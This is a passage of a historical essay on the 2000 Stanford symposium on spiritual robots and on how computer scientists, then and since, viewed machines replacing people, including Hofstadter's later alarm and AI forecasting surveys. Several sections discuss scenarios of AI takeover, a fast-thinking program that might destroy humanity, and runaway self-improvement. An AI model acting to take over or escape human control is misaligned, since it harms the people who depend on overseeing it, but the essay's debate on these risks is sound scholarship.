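The order of the talks matters little, but the accounts disagree about it even though they were written within days of the event, so the livelier stories from that afternoon may be unreliable too. The reporters' sympathies also differed. Several reports come from a mailing list of extropians, who hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits, and who mostly found Joy gloomy, but the Ceptual Institute's reporter thought him very sensible.

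### How Hofstadter chose the panel

Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel. One attendee, Ken Clements, took him to mean that he had invited nobody from the anti-technology movement, which left Joy to represent it alone. Linksvayer corrected him, saying that Hofstadter had left out people who believe intelligence requires a biological brain, which is quite different from believing that technology is bad. The Slashdot summary supports Linksvayer. It reports that no panelist seemed to doubt that intelligent machines would eventually be possible, and that Hofstadter admitted this was partly because of how he had chosen the panel.

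The fact that eight eminent people agreed such machines are possible is therefore no evidence that they are. Hofstadter had a reasonable motive for arranging this agreement. According to the Ceptual Institute's reporter, he wanted the panel to discuss how people should deal with such machines. Kurzweil and Searle had already argued about consciousness at Telecosm and in The New York Review of Books, neither had conceded, and a third debate could easily have filled the afternoon.

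Some of the public wanted the omitted question answered first. The Slashdot editor who posted the advance notice asked whether computers could be conscious at all, adding that "Aibo, after all, is not Fido". (Aibo was Sony's robot dog.)

A reader of the Slashdot summary complained about a different gap, writing that Hofstadter should have asked researchers in neural networks, machine learning and robotics instead of people who wrote popular books. Many of those researchers, the reader said, had chosen their careers because they expected to build intelligent machines within their lifetimes. The complaint was a little unfair to Moravec, who had spent decades on robots, and to Koza. But it looks stronger now, because today's language models are based on neural networks and nobody on the panel was known mainly for work on them, though a specialist might not have forecast any better.

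Hofstadter would have preferred a different title. Clements remembered it as "Who will be we in 2100?", in a message that Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, quoted the next day. The Ceptual Institute's reporter remembered it as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", leaving the century to the listener. The rhyming version sounds more like Hofstadter, who had written a book about translating a French poem. Either title changes the problem, because people who come to regard intelligent machines as part of "we" may not see a world run by machines as replacement, even though biological humans would have disappeared from it. Clements thought the discussion became interesting when Moravec took up the philosophy of identity.

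In his introduction, Hofstadter also distinguished two ways the planet might meet disaster. In the "High IQ" version, intelligent machines take over and perhaps eliminate humanity. In the "Low IQ" version, runaway nanotechnology turns everything into gray goo. Kaplan wrote down these labels, which separate two dangers that Joy's article had conflated. Only the first concerns spiritual robots.

The Ceptual Institute's report also describes two cartoons that Hofstadter may have shown. In the first, a fish tells another fish that life out of water is a crazy idea, while a frog hops ashore just outside the picture. In the second, a scientist dismisses thinking machines just as scornfully, while a robot waits outside the frame. The cartoons are a fair reply to anyone who calls thinking machines unimaginable, but they don't help predict when such machines might arrive, since the fish's view would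 have been correct for a very long time.

### Soon or late, danger or benefit

The panelists already agreed that intelligent machines were possible. Linksvayer noticed that they disagreed over whether human-level machines would come within a few decades or much later, and over whether people should give up dangerous technologies or keep developing them. The table combines what each man said at Stanford with the dates that Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy gave in print.

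| Speaker | When machines match people | What to do about the dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | By 2029 | Continue, with defences and, he conceded, some caution |
| Moravec | About 2040 | Continue, because nobody can stop it |
| Joy | Possibly by 2030 | Relinquish the most dangerous work |
| Holland | After 2100 | Regulate, discuss, and avoid unrecoverable mistakes |
| Koza | Only with far more computing power | Leaned towards Joy |
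| Merkle | Gave no date | Do more research before deciding |
| Kelly | Gave no date | Train the machines well, then let them go |
| Drake | Took no clear side | Took no clear side |

Koza's place in the last column is based only on Linksvayer's impression. The table also simplifies Koza's and Holland's doubts about software, Merkle's case for research, and Kelly's hopes for our mechanical children.

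According to Kaplan's notes, Kurzweil said that by 2050, $1,000 would buy at least as much computing power as all the human brains on Earth. This follows from the curve he published the next year, which gives about 4 × 10²⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2050. At his estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second per brain, that equals 20 billion brains. But if computing power per dollar keeps growing at the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured up to 2025, $1,000 will buy the computing power of fewer than 200 brains in 2050.

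Joy more or less accepted Kurzweil's timetable and was worried for that reason. Holland rejected the timetable but still took the dangers seriously. According to Kaplan's account, Holland told the audience that the builders of the atomic bomb had faced dangers of the same type, and that the way to deal with them was to set up bodies to regulate the work and promote discussion of it. He said the main thing was to avoid mistakes from which nobody could recover.

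The bomb project offers a good example of what Holland wanted. Before the first test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. They could do this because they understood the nuclear reactions involved. Holland complained that nobody had a comparable theory of machine intelligence, so a committee trying to rule out an unrecoverable mistake would have much less to calculate with. His advice suits gray goo better, since Freitas would soon show how much simple physics could establish about it.

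Jones thought Joy's talk was more moderate in tone than his article. Jones had arrived with what he called misconceptions from *Wired*, and he believed Joy would have persuaded more people by publishing the talk instead. In a passage that impressed the Slashdot writer, Joy used a Roman maxim that rigidly applying even a just law can produce the greatest injustice. Joy said he valued free information and the search for truth, but that people should not follow those principles so rigidly that they brought about the "democratization of evil".

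Linksvayer understood Joy to have put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. That range may combine the two estimates in Joy's article, both of which came from other people. Leslie's was at least 30 percent, and Kurzweil's implied less than 50. If Joy read out both, a listener could easily have remembered them as Joy's own range.

Kelly promised to answer the question in the title, which he said perhaps nobody else on the panel would do. The audience laughed and applauded. After going through the six words, he answered "no way". That was firmer than his argument, because he had just said that it was very hard to know what technology would do. In his written version, on The Technium, he says only that replacement seems unlikely.

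### Frank Drake's telescopes

Drake had the hardest job, since his work concerned intelligence that had nothing to do with computers. He was known for the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out signals we could detect. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by other factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the share of inhabited planets where intelligence evolves. The last factor is the number of years a civilisation keeps transmitting. Drake showed a cartoon in which an alien stands beside him at the blackboard and strikes out a factor of 0.2, which makes his estimate five times as large.

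His talk was mostly about equipment. He said that a radio telescope cost about the same per pound as hamburger, and had for many years. Electronics kept getting cheaper, however, so astronomers had begun to link many small dishes together instead of building one large one. A hundred dishes ten metres across collect as much signal as a single hundred-metre dish and, if a dish's weight rises with the cube of its diameter, contain only a tenth of the metal. They also need a hundred receivers and a computer to combine the signals, so the design makes sense only when electronics are cheap.

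Drake estimated that search technology would have to improve about a thousandfold to monitor the whole sky over a broad range of frequencies. That is ten doublings, or fifteen years at one doubling every 18 months, but the price of metal for the dishes does not fall that fast. The Allen Telescope Array in California, which followed the many-dishes plan, opened in 2007 with 42 of its intended 350 dishes.

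The symposium's question bears on the last factor in Drake's equation, the length of time a civilisation transmits detectable signals. If civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after they learn to make self-copying machines, few transmit for long. If machines usually succeed their makers and keep transmitting, the signals could last for millions of years, and astronomers would be more likely to hear from the machines than from the species that built them.

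### Jokes at Joy's expense, and one of his own

Jones thought Joy did "an admirable job" in front of a hostile audience, and another attendee heard several people call him "Kill Joy". According to Jeff Davis, Joy became dejected because the crowd forgot his warning as soon as he had finished and went back to enjoying the talk of wonderful technology. The audience may have disliked his mood more than his reasoning, since about half of them raised their hands to say that nanotechnology favours the attacker.

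Late in the day, Kurzweil read out a fake press release. According to the Ceptual Institute's report, it had Joy announcing that he would stop all development of software and hardware because of the harm it might do. Everyone else laughed, including the reporter, but Joy looked hurt. The joke was closer to Joy's real opinion than the audience probably knew. He had written in his article that he might be making tools for building the technology that replaces our species. He added that he could imagine coming to think his work made the world more dangerous, and that he would then be morally obliged to stop.

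Less than half an hour later, just before the end, Kurzweil conceded, as the same reporter remembered it, that going full speed ahead with every line of research was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The reporter believed he meant it and regretted only that it came so late. This account comes from a single witness who was on Joy's side, but it fits what Kurzweil wrote afterwards about giving up particular designs. He was apparently voicing the part of his view that he shared with Joy rather than changing his mind.

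Joy himself got one big laugh with a remark about operating systems, the programs such as Windows and Unix that run a computer's basic functions. Wired News, as quoted by Damien Broderick, reported him saying, "The size seems to be Moore's Law. Its function is fixed." According to the Slashdot summary, Holland prompted this by asking how much progress operating systems had made in thirty years. Davis says Hofstadter asked the question, possibly to cheer Joy up, and that Joy's answer was, in cruder words, a bigger pile of the same rubbish. Broderick, reading the quotation in Australia, did not see the joke. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a twenty-year-old writer on artificial intelligence, explained that Windows would need twice the computing resources every eighteen months to keep doing the same things.

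The joke made a serious point, which helped Holland most. Joy, who had written a large part of an operating system, was saying that three decades of faster hardware had mostly made operating systems bigger. He exaggerated a little. By commonly quoted estimates, one family of Microsoft operating systems grew from between 4 and 5 million lines of code in 1993 to more than 29 million in 2000, doubling about every two and a half years, but the later version also did more. Still, Joy publicly doubted that programmers made good use of the computing power they already had, even though he expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030.

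Joy and Merkle sat next to each other for most of the day and argued several times, but neither conceded. Accounts of their best-known exchange differ. In the Slashdot summary, Joy's question about attack and defence concerned biological weapons, but the Ceptual Institute's reporter heard him ask about nanotechnology. The Slashdot version makes Merkle's answer more awkward, because he wanted to research the effect of nanotechnology.

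Near the end, Joy quietly told the room that people did not realise where the qualities under discussion, such as drives and motivations, come from. When the formal session ended, a group gathered round him in the hallway and kept him there for most of an hour.

Hofstadter was somewhat disappointed. He had said openly that he organised the meeting for selfish reasons, to find an idea that would make sense of it all, and he told the Ceptual Institute's reporter afterwards that he had heard no new idea that did. He declined an invitation to write something for the institute's website, saying that he never got involved with anything to do with the internet.

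### A moderator who disliked the subject

Hofstadter believed that machines could think. He regarded the brain as physical matter obeying physical laws, which a computer could in principle simulate, so he disagreed with Searle. But he had always expected thinking machines to be far off. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat every human chess player, which Deep Blue disproved in 1997.

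Music disturbed Hofstadter more. According to Stanford University, the largest of several symposia he held there that November dealt with musical composition, and one of its two main subjects was EMI, a program by the composer David Cope. EMI cut a composer's works into short fragments, looked for patterns that recurred from piece to piece, and joined the fragments into new music that followed the same patterns. One of its imitations of Chopin was coherent and close to his music, though not quite the same. Hofstadter played it on his own piano and was deeply troubled.

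Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, describes what happened next in her book *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At the Eastman School of Music, Hofstadter had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by the program EMI, then asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty chose wrongly. One vote on two pieces is weak evidence, since people who were only guessing would be wrong half the time, but it was enough for Hofstadter that experts had to guess. He had thought that only a mind that had lived and suffered could produce moving music. If a program could do so by rearranging fragments, either the program had more depth than it appeared to or people had less than he had hoped.

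When he read Kurzweil and Moravec, he feared that machines might overtake people, and that they might do it by methods so simple that they diminished what people had most valued in themselves. The second fear does not depend on anyone being killed or put out of work, and nobody else on the panel seems to have felt it as strongly.

Hofstadter explained why he had taken the books seriously in an essay, *Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity*, published in 2005 in a volume honouring Holland. It opens with the "curious coterie" of books in which writers at the end of the century had announced humanity's successors. Besides those by Kurzweil and Moravec, he named Broderick's *The Spike* and Kelly's *Out of Control*. He wrote that a serious reader would have had little reason to bother with such wild claims, except that the writers had the most respectable credentials and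 serious publications had reviewed the books, often favourably. President Clinton had presented Kurzweil with the National Medal of Technology around the time Joy's article came out.

The two men's credentials and good reviews were reason to consider their claims but not to believe them, and Hofstadter noticed how little scrutiny the claims had received. McGinn, in his *New York Times* review, had questioned what the two men wrote about consciousness but accepted their extraordinary technical claims at face value. A panel that included the inventors of genetic algorithms and genetic programming was a sensible way to examine those claims.

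He still disliked the material. In 2007 he told *American Scientist* that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books blended solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that he found it very hard to separate them, and he compared the result to good food mixed with dog excrement. That also explains why he would not simply ignore the books, since somebody had to sort the solid ideas from the crazy ones.

Hofstadter made a similar appeal in May 2006, when he and Kurzweil returned to Stanford for the Singularity Summit. In *Is the singularity near?*, a blogger who attended called him one of the less hostile sceptics and thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger could not yet see much science in it. Two years later, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, Hofstadter said he preferred a world where computers were "still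 very very stupid". He thought it would certainly "spell the end of human life" if Kurzweil's ideas came true.

### How Hofstadter changed his mind

In May 2014, with Mitchell in the room, Hofstadter told about twenty Google engineers that their work terrified him. Some of them had entered the field after reading his *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He still strongly doubted that Kurzweil was right, but he worried that Kurzweil might be wrong only about the timescale. He feared that people would see nothing happening until computers were suddenly more intelligent than they were, and he did not want his children to be "left in the dust".

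He continued to show publicly how little the programs understood. In *The Atlantic* in 2018, he tested Google Translate with an English passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program's translation, "sa voiture et sa voiture", lost the contrast between his and hers. A French speaker who understood the passage would have found another way to express it. In *The Economist* in 2022, he asked the language model GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date in October 2016.

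Both tests were fair and exposed real failures. But they measured only particular programs available at the time, and companies released much better ones within a few years. Hofstadter had made the same kind of judgement about chess in 1979.

By the summer of 2023, Hofstadter no longer thought that human-level machines were far away. He told an interviewer that he thought about the subject practically every day and it depressed him more than anything had for a very long time. He considered it conceivable, but not certain, that machines would destroy humanity. Even if they did not, he thought people might become a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent, which we would understand no better than cockroaches understand us. He told the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks that artificial brains do not have to fit inside a skull and are improving at an astounding rate, while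 human intelligence is not.

Douglas Hofstadter was particularly surprised that signals pass through a language model's layers in only one direction, because he had never expected deep thinking to come out of such a network. His theory of the mind depended on loops. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he had argued that a self arises when a system represents its own activity and that representation affects what the system does next.

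Language models contain a kind of loop. The model produces one fragment of text, adds it to the text so far, and runs through its layers again to produce the next. Only the chosen fragment returns to the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, that is at most about 17 bits of information, whereas each layer handles thousands of numbers at once. The process is like a person thinking by writing notes and rereading them. Hofstadter's theory could therefore still hold in some form, but the loop carries much less information than he had supposed a thinking system would need.

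He still did not admire what the programs wrote. The same summer, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about GPT-4's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the piece hollow and nothing like him. That opinion is compatible with what he said in the interview, which concerned where the technology was heading rather than the quality of one piece of writing. On the first dispute at Stanford, he had moved from Holland's side to Kurzweil's. He had never shared Kurzweil's pleasure at the prospect, and it seemed worse to him now that he expected it sooner.

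## Which computer scientists took replacement seriously

On the Stanford panel, Kurzweil and Moravec thought machines would overtake people within decades and were content with that, while Joy found the same forecast alarming. Holland and Koza thought human-level machines were possible but distant, yet they were more cautious about the dangers than Kurzweil or Moravec. By 2023 Hofstadter expected much the same future as Kurzweil and, like Joy, dreaded it.

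Hofstadter chose panelists who believed in thinking machines, so they don't represent computer scientists in general. Several well-known researchers outside the panel wrote about replacement in the same years, and their reasons for worrying or not worrying varied more than the panelists' did.

### Machines as descendants

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, welcomed replacement as openly as Moravec did. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered, "Yes, but they will be our children."

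Minsky began with medicine. Better health care had lengthened the average life, but hardly anyone lived past about 115. Surgeons would learn to replace most worn-out organs, he wrote, but a person who received somebody else's brain would lose his own knowledge and identity. Engineers would therefore have to replace the brain part by part, copying enough of what each part did to keep the others working. Anyone who did this would become a machine, so Minsky saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

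He also thought the brain learned too slowly. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed many memory experiments and found that people could not retain more than about two bits of information a second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would learn:

2 × 43,200 × 36,525 ≈ 3 billion bits,

which would fit on a compact disc. Landauer's figure came from tests with text, pictures and music, and Minsky only assumed that skills such as painting and skiing had similar limits. He expected people to design mind children that thought a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year.

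Minsky noticed the danger that later worried Joy, but gave it one sentence in a cheerful article. An assembler that copied itself once a week would have a billion descendants in less than a year, and he warned that people must always take care with things that can reproduce.

He was more troubled by how audiences responded to his ideas. In his informal polls, at least three-quarters of people seemed to think that lives were already too long, while his scientist friends wanted centuries to finish their work. The polls are weak evidence, but they suggest a problem with his argument, because "us" and "them" merge only if people agree to become machines. If most people refused, they would have to live alongside the mind children.

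The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had a similar reason for not worrying. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) wrote that reporters always asked him whether clever robots would take over. He had concluded that they never would, because no ordinary people would be left for them to take over from. Thousands of deaf people already had implants wired to their nerves, and a colleague who had lost both legs walked around the laboratory on prototype robotic ones. Before long, he thought, students might need an internet connection in their heads to have a chance in exams. He expected people who had merged with machines to stay a step ahead of pure robots.

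This is true only while the human part contributes something. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but the programs improved until the player added very little. The same could happen to Brooks's merged people if their slow neurons held back the rest. His "never" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Joy feared a world without unmodified people, among other outcomes.

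In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, Brooks (2000) argued that people are machines made of molecules, so it should be possible in principle to build other machines that want and feel. Robots at the time were nowhere near that. They couldn't tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board, and they were less dexterous than a one-year-old.

He expected two kinds of robot to develop. People would feel empathy for some robots and might eventually have to treat them as equals. Others would be appliances that, like refrigerators, worked around the clock without raising any ethical questions. Builders could be sure of this division only if they knew which designs produce feelings, which nobody knew then or knows now.

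Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was much less cheerful. He gave his 1997 book *March of the Machines* the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. He reasoned that people dominate the Earth because they are more intelligent than other animals, so machines that became more intelligent than people would dominate people. Intelligence is surely a large part of the explanation, but people also evolved to compete for food and territory, and machines need not have any such drive. Warwick responded by trying to merge with machines, and in 2002 surgeons connected an array of electrodes to a nerve in his arm.

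Hugo de Garis was trying to build artificial brains. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a war that could kill billions, between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. Like Joy, he thought the work might lead to catastrophe, but he kept building and did not conclude that researchers should give it up.

### Possible, with no date

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, named artificial intelligence in the 1950s. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) wrote "Sure" in answer to whether people would ever reach human-level AI, and added that we or our descendants would have smart robot servants.

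In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) explained that nobody could predict when AI would reach human-level intelligence, because most AI researchers believed that the field needed fundamentally new ideas. He did not think that computer speed was the obstacle. Some researchers studied the brain, and others studied the problems that the world presents to any intelligent being. He thought both approaches should eventually succeed, though both seemed to be progressing slowly.

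McCarthy agreed with Holland that the missing ingredient was theory, but he was more consistent, because if nobody can predict when the necessary ideas will come, nobody can promise that they won't come before 2100. He was wrong, however, about what those ideas would have to look like. He held that when computers do worse than people at a task, or need far more computation to do as well, their designers don't understand the mental mechanisms the task requires. That is probably still true of language models, whose developers cannot fully explain them, but the developers built working models without that understanding.

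McCarthy also thought that an AI system might raise itself to higher and higher levels of intelligence by thinking about AI, though no existing program could begin to do so. Others expected machines to surpass people through this process. When McCarthy referred to servants, he assumed that machines able to improve themselves this way would still obey.

The prospect sometimes frightened Benjamin Kuipers, another AI researcher. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers (2006) imagined that his laboratory finished a human-level program at noon one Friday and everybody went off to celebrate, leaving the computers on. If the program thought a million times faster than a person, it would have had more than 8,200 years of thinking time by noon on Monday. It might destroy humanity, leave, or become something nobody could imagine. Kuipers said he didn't worry much, because the program would most likely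 have gone mad with boredom.

Boredom is a poor safeguard, since there is no particular reason to build it into a machine. A better objection is to the factor of a million. Kuipers and Minsky both took it from the speed of electronic components, but a mind needs a vast number of components working together. By Moravec's figures, an ordinary computer of 2008 was about 14,000 times slower than a brain. A human-level program running on one for 72 hours would have done about eighteen seconds' worth of human thinking, and a laboratory with a hundred such computers might have done half an hour's worth. The first human-level program could think much faster than people only if its makers already had far more computing power than it needed to run at human speed.

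### Waiting for evidence

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, dismissed forecasts of either kind. He answered Joy in *Not By Reason Alone*, a 2000 column in MIT Technology Review, writing that computer scientists should "absolutely not" stop their research to prevent machines from surpassing humanity.

His main reason was that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. In 1963 he and his colleagues built computers that many people could use at once, to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The government paid for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, partly to avoid buying computers for all its contractors. Both projects succeeded instead because they let people share information. Joy wanted to judge technologies in advance, but people could not agree even in hindsight whether the car had done more good than harm.

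Dertouzos also saw no sign that machines were becoming intelligent. Chips were getting faster, but "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." He thought people should wait to find out whether the dangers were more than imaginary, and be ready to stop when danger was imminent.

If the effects of research are unforeseeable, nobody can be sure it will be safe. Waiting for evidence of danger is sensible with most technologies, because the first accidents are small. It works badly for anything that copies itself, because disaster may soon follow the first clear sign of danger. Joy had made such self-copying technologies the centre of his case.

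In a letter to the magazine, Kurzweil made much the same criticism from the opposite position. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the two men both rejected relinquishment but disagreed about nearly everything else. Kurzweil thought Dertouzos was shortsighted to doubt the dangers. He argued that machines could be dangerous before they reached human level, and that computer viruses already copied themselves without being intelligent. As proof that machines were getting smarter, he described a conversation with a German speaker through a program that translated for both of them.

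Dertouzos replied that his laboratory had systems that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only when the speaker kept to a narrow subject such as the weather or booking a flight. He thought that calling these systems intelligent used the word too loosely. He wrote that nobody yet had grounds for claiming that machines would become intelligent or that they never would, and that he didn't object to people believing either as long as they presented it as a belief.

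He also argued against Joy that good and evil are in people, so the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology equals the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same through the ages. Joy could have accepted this and still objected that technology can increase the harm one evil person does. If one person in a million would kill as many others as he could, a knife would let him kill a few, but an engineered disease might let him kill millions.

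### The positions compared

The table sets these views beside those of the five panelists who had most to say about machine intelligence.

| | Are such machines possible? | How soon? | Would they displace people? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes | By 2029 | No, people will merge with them | Continue, and give up only particular designs |
| Moravec | Yes | About 2040 | Yes, after a comfortable retirement | Continue, since nobody can stop it |
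| Joy | Probably | Perhaps by 2030 | Yes, possibly by extinction | Give up the most dangerous research |
| Holland | Yes | After 2100 | Made no firm prediction | Regulate and discuss |
| Koza | Yes | Only with far more computing power | Made no firm prediction | Leaned towards Joy |
| Minsky | Yes | Gave no date | Yes, as our children | Decide what the children should be like |
| Brooks | Yes, in principle | Gave no date | No, people will merge first | Keep working robots free of feelings |
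| McCarthy | Yes | Unpredictable | No, they will be servants | Look for new ideas |
| Dertouzos | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence yet | Continue, and watch for danger |

Moravec gave slightly different dates in different texts. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Nobody in the table called intelligent machines impossible. That claim came mostly from philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus, although Bringsjord, an AI researcher, doubted that the mind was a computation. McCarthy mentioned that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds, calling the idea of artificial intelligence obscene, anti-human and immoral. People can hold that view whether or not the machines are possible, and it is a reason to stop building them even if they would be perfectly safe.

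The researchers who were not alarmed had different reasons. Brooks thought intelligent machines would be harmless because people would join them, and McCarthy thought they would be harmless because they would serve people. Brown and Duguid thought such machines were too far off to matter, and Lanier expected bad software to hold them back. Dertouzos thought there was nothing definite enough to discuss. A machine that talks fluently and writes programs seriously weakens Brown and Duguid's claim that intelligent machines are far off, and it provides some of the evidence Dertouzos asked for. It doesn't directly affect McCarthy's hope that machines will remain servants, because that depends on what the machines try to do.

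Some researchers may have said nothing because they weren't trying to build a human-level machine. In his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy noted that progress had been slow but definite, and that sponsors wanted to exploit what the field had already discovered. Many people had therefore redefined AI so that humans kept part of each task. Someone working on a program to help doctors read X-rays has little professional reason to ask whether machines will replace humanity.

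### Reviews and replies

Moravec's list of reviews, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, has 18 entries dating from the autumn of 1998 to May 2000, including reviews in newspapers, trade papers for booksellers and librarians, and science-fiction magazines. Only *Nature* and *SIAM News*, the newspaper of a society of applied mathematicians, were written chiefly for working scientists or mathematicians, and the list includes no computer science journals. An author's own list may have gaps, but this one fits Hofstadter's observation that the reviews left the technical claims largely unexamined. Philosophers and mathematicians wrote most of the serious reviews.

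Casti's review in *Nature* treated the books as a forecast about the fate of humanity. Case, writing in *SIAM News*, had little faith in robot poets and composers, but he thought Moravec was right about jobs and that this alone made the book worth reading.

Moravec pictured the world's workers as a triangle, with many badly paid people at the bottom and a small elite at the top. Robots would enter at the bottom and push people upwards and eventually out through the top. Case thought computers were instead already replacing middle managers and skilled production workers, leaving jobs that were either too complicated for a machine or too cheap to be worth automating. As machines improved, he expected people to lose jobs at both the top and the bottom. Poor countries would suffer most, because factories without workers could move close to their customers and cheap labour would lose its value.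 Within forty years, most labourers might be "unemployable at any wage".

He was right about the loss of middling jobs, which economists soon documented in several rich countries and named job polarisation. His prediction about total employment has not come true so far. The American unemployment rate was a little over 4 percent in 2025, and factories in Asia that relied on cheap labour grew enormously in the years after his review. But his forty-year forecast runs until about 2040, and he tied the collapse to robots that could do most physical work, which nobody has built yet.

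Case also reported that Moravec took his model for a comfortable retirement from the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do most of the work and citizens receive free education, health care and undemanding government jobs. This is a better precedent than it may seem, because in some of these countries citizens remain in charge even though foreigners greatly outnumber them. The citizens keep control because the police and the army answer to them. A similar arrangement with robots would last only if people could rely on the robots that did the policing.

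Joy complained in 2001 that the technology industry had hardly responded to his article, although it had plenty of readers. Slashdot users were arguing about it in March 2000, and an early commenter predicted that people would always build in safeguards because they feared a Frankenstein's monster. Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Dertouzos, who ran one of the largest computer science laboratories in the country, both answered Joy within months. But Joy had asked companies to change what they worked on. The exchange of essays did not commit anyone to doing so, and in most of the essays the writers told companies they could carry on.

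The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, listed six risks of the field, from lost jobs to the end of the human race. The discussion took up a few of the book's more than a thousand pages, but it presented the question to a large share of the next generation of AI researchers.

In a 2012 article in *The Atlantic*, Moshe Vardi, editor of the Association for Computing Machinery's main magazine, returned to Joy's article. He expected machines to be able to do a very large part of human work by 2045 and concluded that people should stop ignoring Joy's question. He was thinking mainly about employment, the part of the subject that Case had also taken most seriously.

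### Second thoughts

Dertouzos died in 2001, McCarthy in 2011, Holland in 2015 and Minsky in 2016, so none of them could compare his opinion with the language models of the 2020s, as Brooks has been able to. In *The Robot Invasion Is Coming*, a later magazine article, Brooks still expected flesh and machines to merge as people replaced worn-out body parts. He also expected robots to take over dangerous, dirty and boring jobs, and people to find better ones, as they had after leaving farm work.

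Since then he has relied more on the argument that such robots are a long way off. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every January. He did not expect a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and he did not expect to live to see one that understood people as well as a six-year-old does. He says people overestimate machines because they see one perform a task well and assume it has the general competence a person would need to do it. This is a good warning, and the slow progress of household robots supports it. It was more convincing when applied to the robots he described in 2000, which failed when anyone asked a question outside their programmed subjects. Today's language models answer questions on almost anything, though they also make mistakes that no competent person would.

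Seth Lloyd, an MIT physicist who works on quantum computers, wrote in *Communal Intelligence* (2019) that he expected computers to match the brain's raw number of operations within about half a century. But he thought a malign intelligence that could take over society was centuries away, so people had plenty of time to make sure they would be safe. Like Holland, he separated speed from ability, but he gave no reason for choosing centuries over decades.

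The philosopher David Chalmers pressed Lloyd with the argument that AI could improve itself. Machines that match people at a wide range of work would also match them at designing AI. A machine slightly better at this than people could design one slightly better than itself, and so on. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that some quantities rise and then level off. Hillis, whom Joy had consulted over dinner twenty years earlier, objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so a very clever machine might be unable to design another. Both objections show that runaway improvement is not certain, but Chalmers had not claimed it was. He replied that even a 10 percent chance would be interesting.

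Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind more completely than anyone else who commented on the symposium. In April 2000 he explained Joy's joke about operating systems on a mailing list. A few months later, with no academic post or degree, he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to speed up the creation of machines smarter than people. Within a few years he had decided that such machines would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give them the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He now wants governments to stop people from building such machines, which goes further than Joy's article did on this subject.

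### What surveys can tell

All these people chose to write or speak about the subject, so we can infer little from their views about the researchers who didn't. There is no known survey of AI researchers from 2000, so we can't say what share of the profession agreed with Holland that human-level machines were more than a century away, or would have thought the discussion silly.

The closest early evidence of computer scientists' views comes from a July 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The conference celebrated fifty years of AI and, according to Moor (2006) in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, was also meant to project where the field was going. In *It's a no-brainer*, Bradbury (2006) reported the verdict that developers still had far to go.

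According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), 41 percent of the participants polled said it would take more than 50 years for computers to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. At most 18 percent therefore expected it before 2056, while Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy had all named earlier dates.

The "never" answers are surprising at a conference in honour of the 1956 meeting, whose organisers conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. But the poll was informal, and nobody recorded how many people answered. AI Impacts cites the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of those who answered were probably students, and that some may have thought "every aspect" included consciousness. On that reading, a person who agreed with Searle could answer "never" and still expect machines to do every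 job.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, has run much larger surveys since 2016. It sent the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 replies remained after the researchers removed those from people they had invited by mistake.

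Respondents to the survey estimated the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

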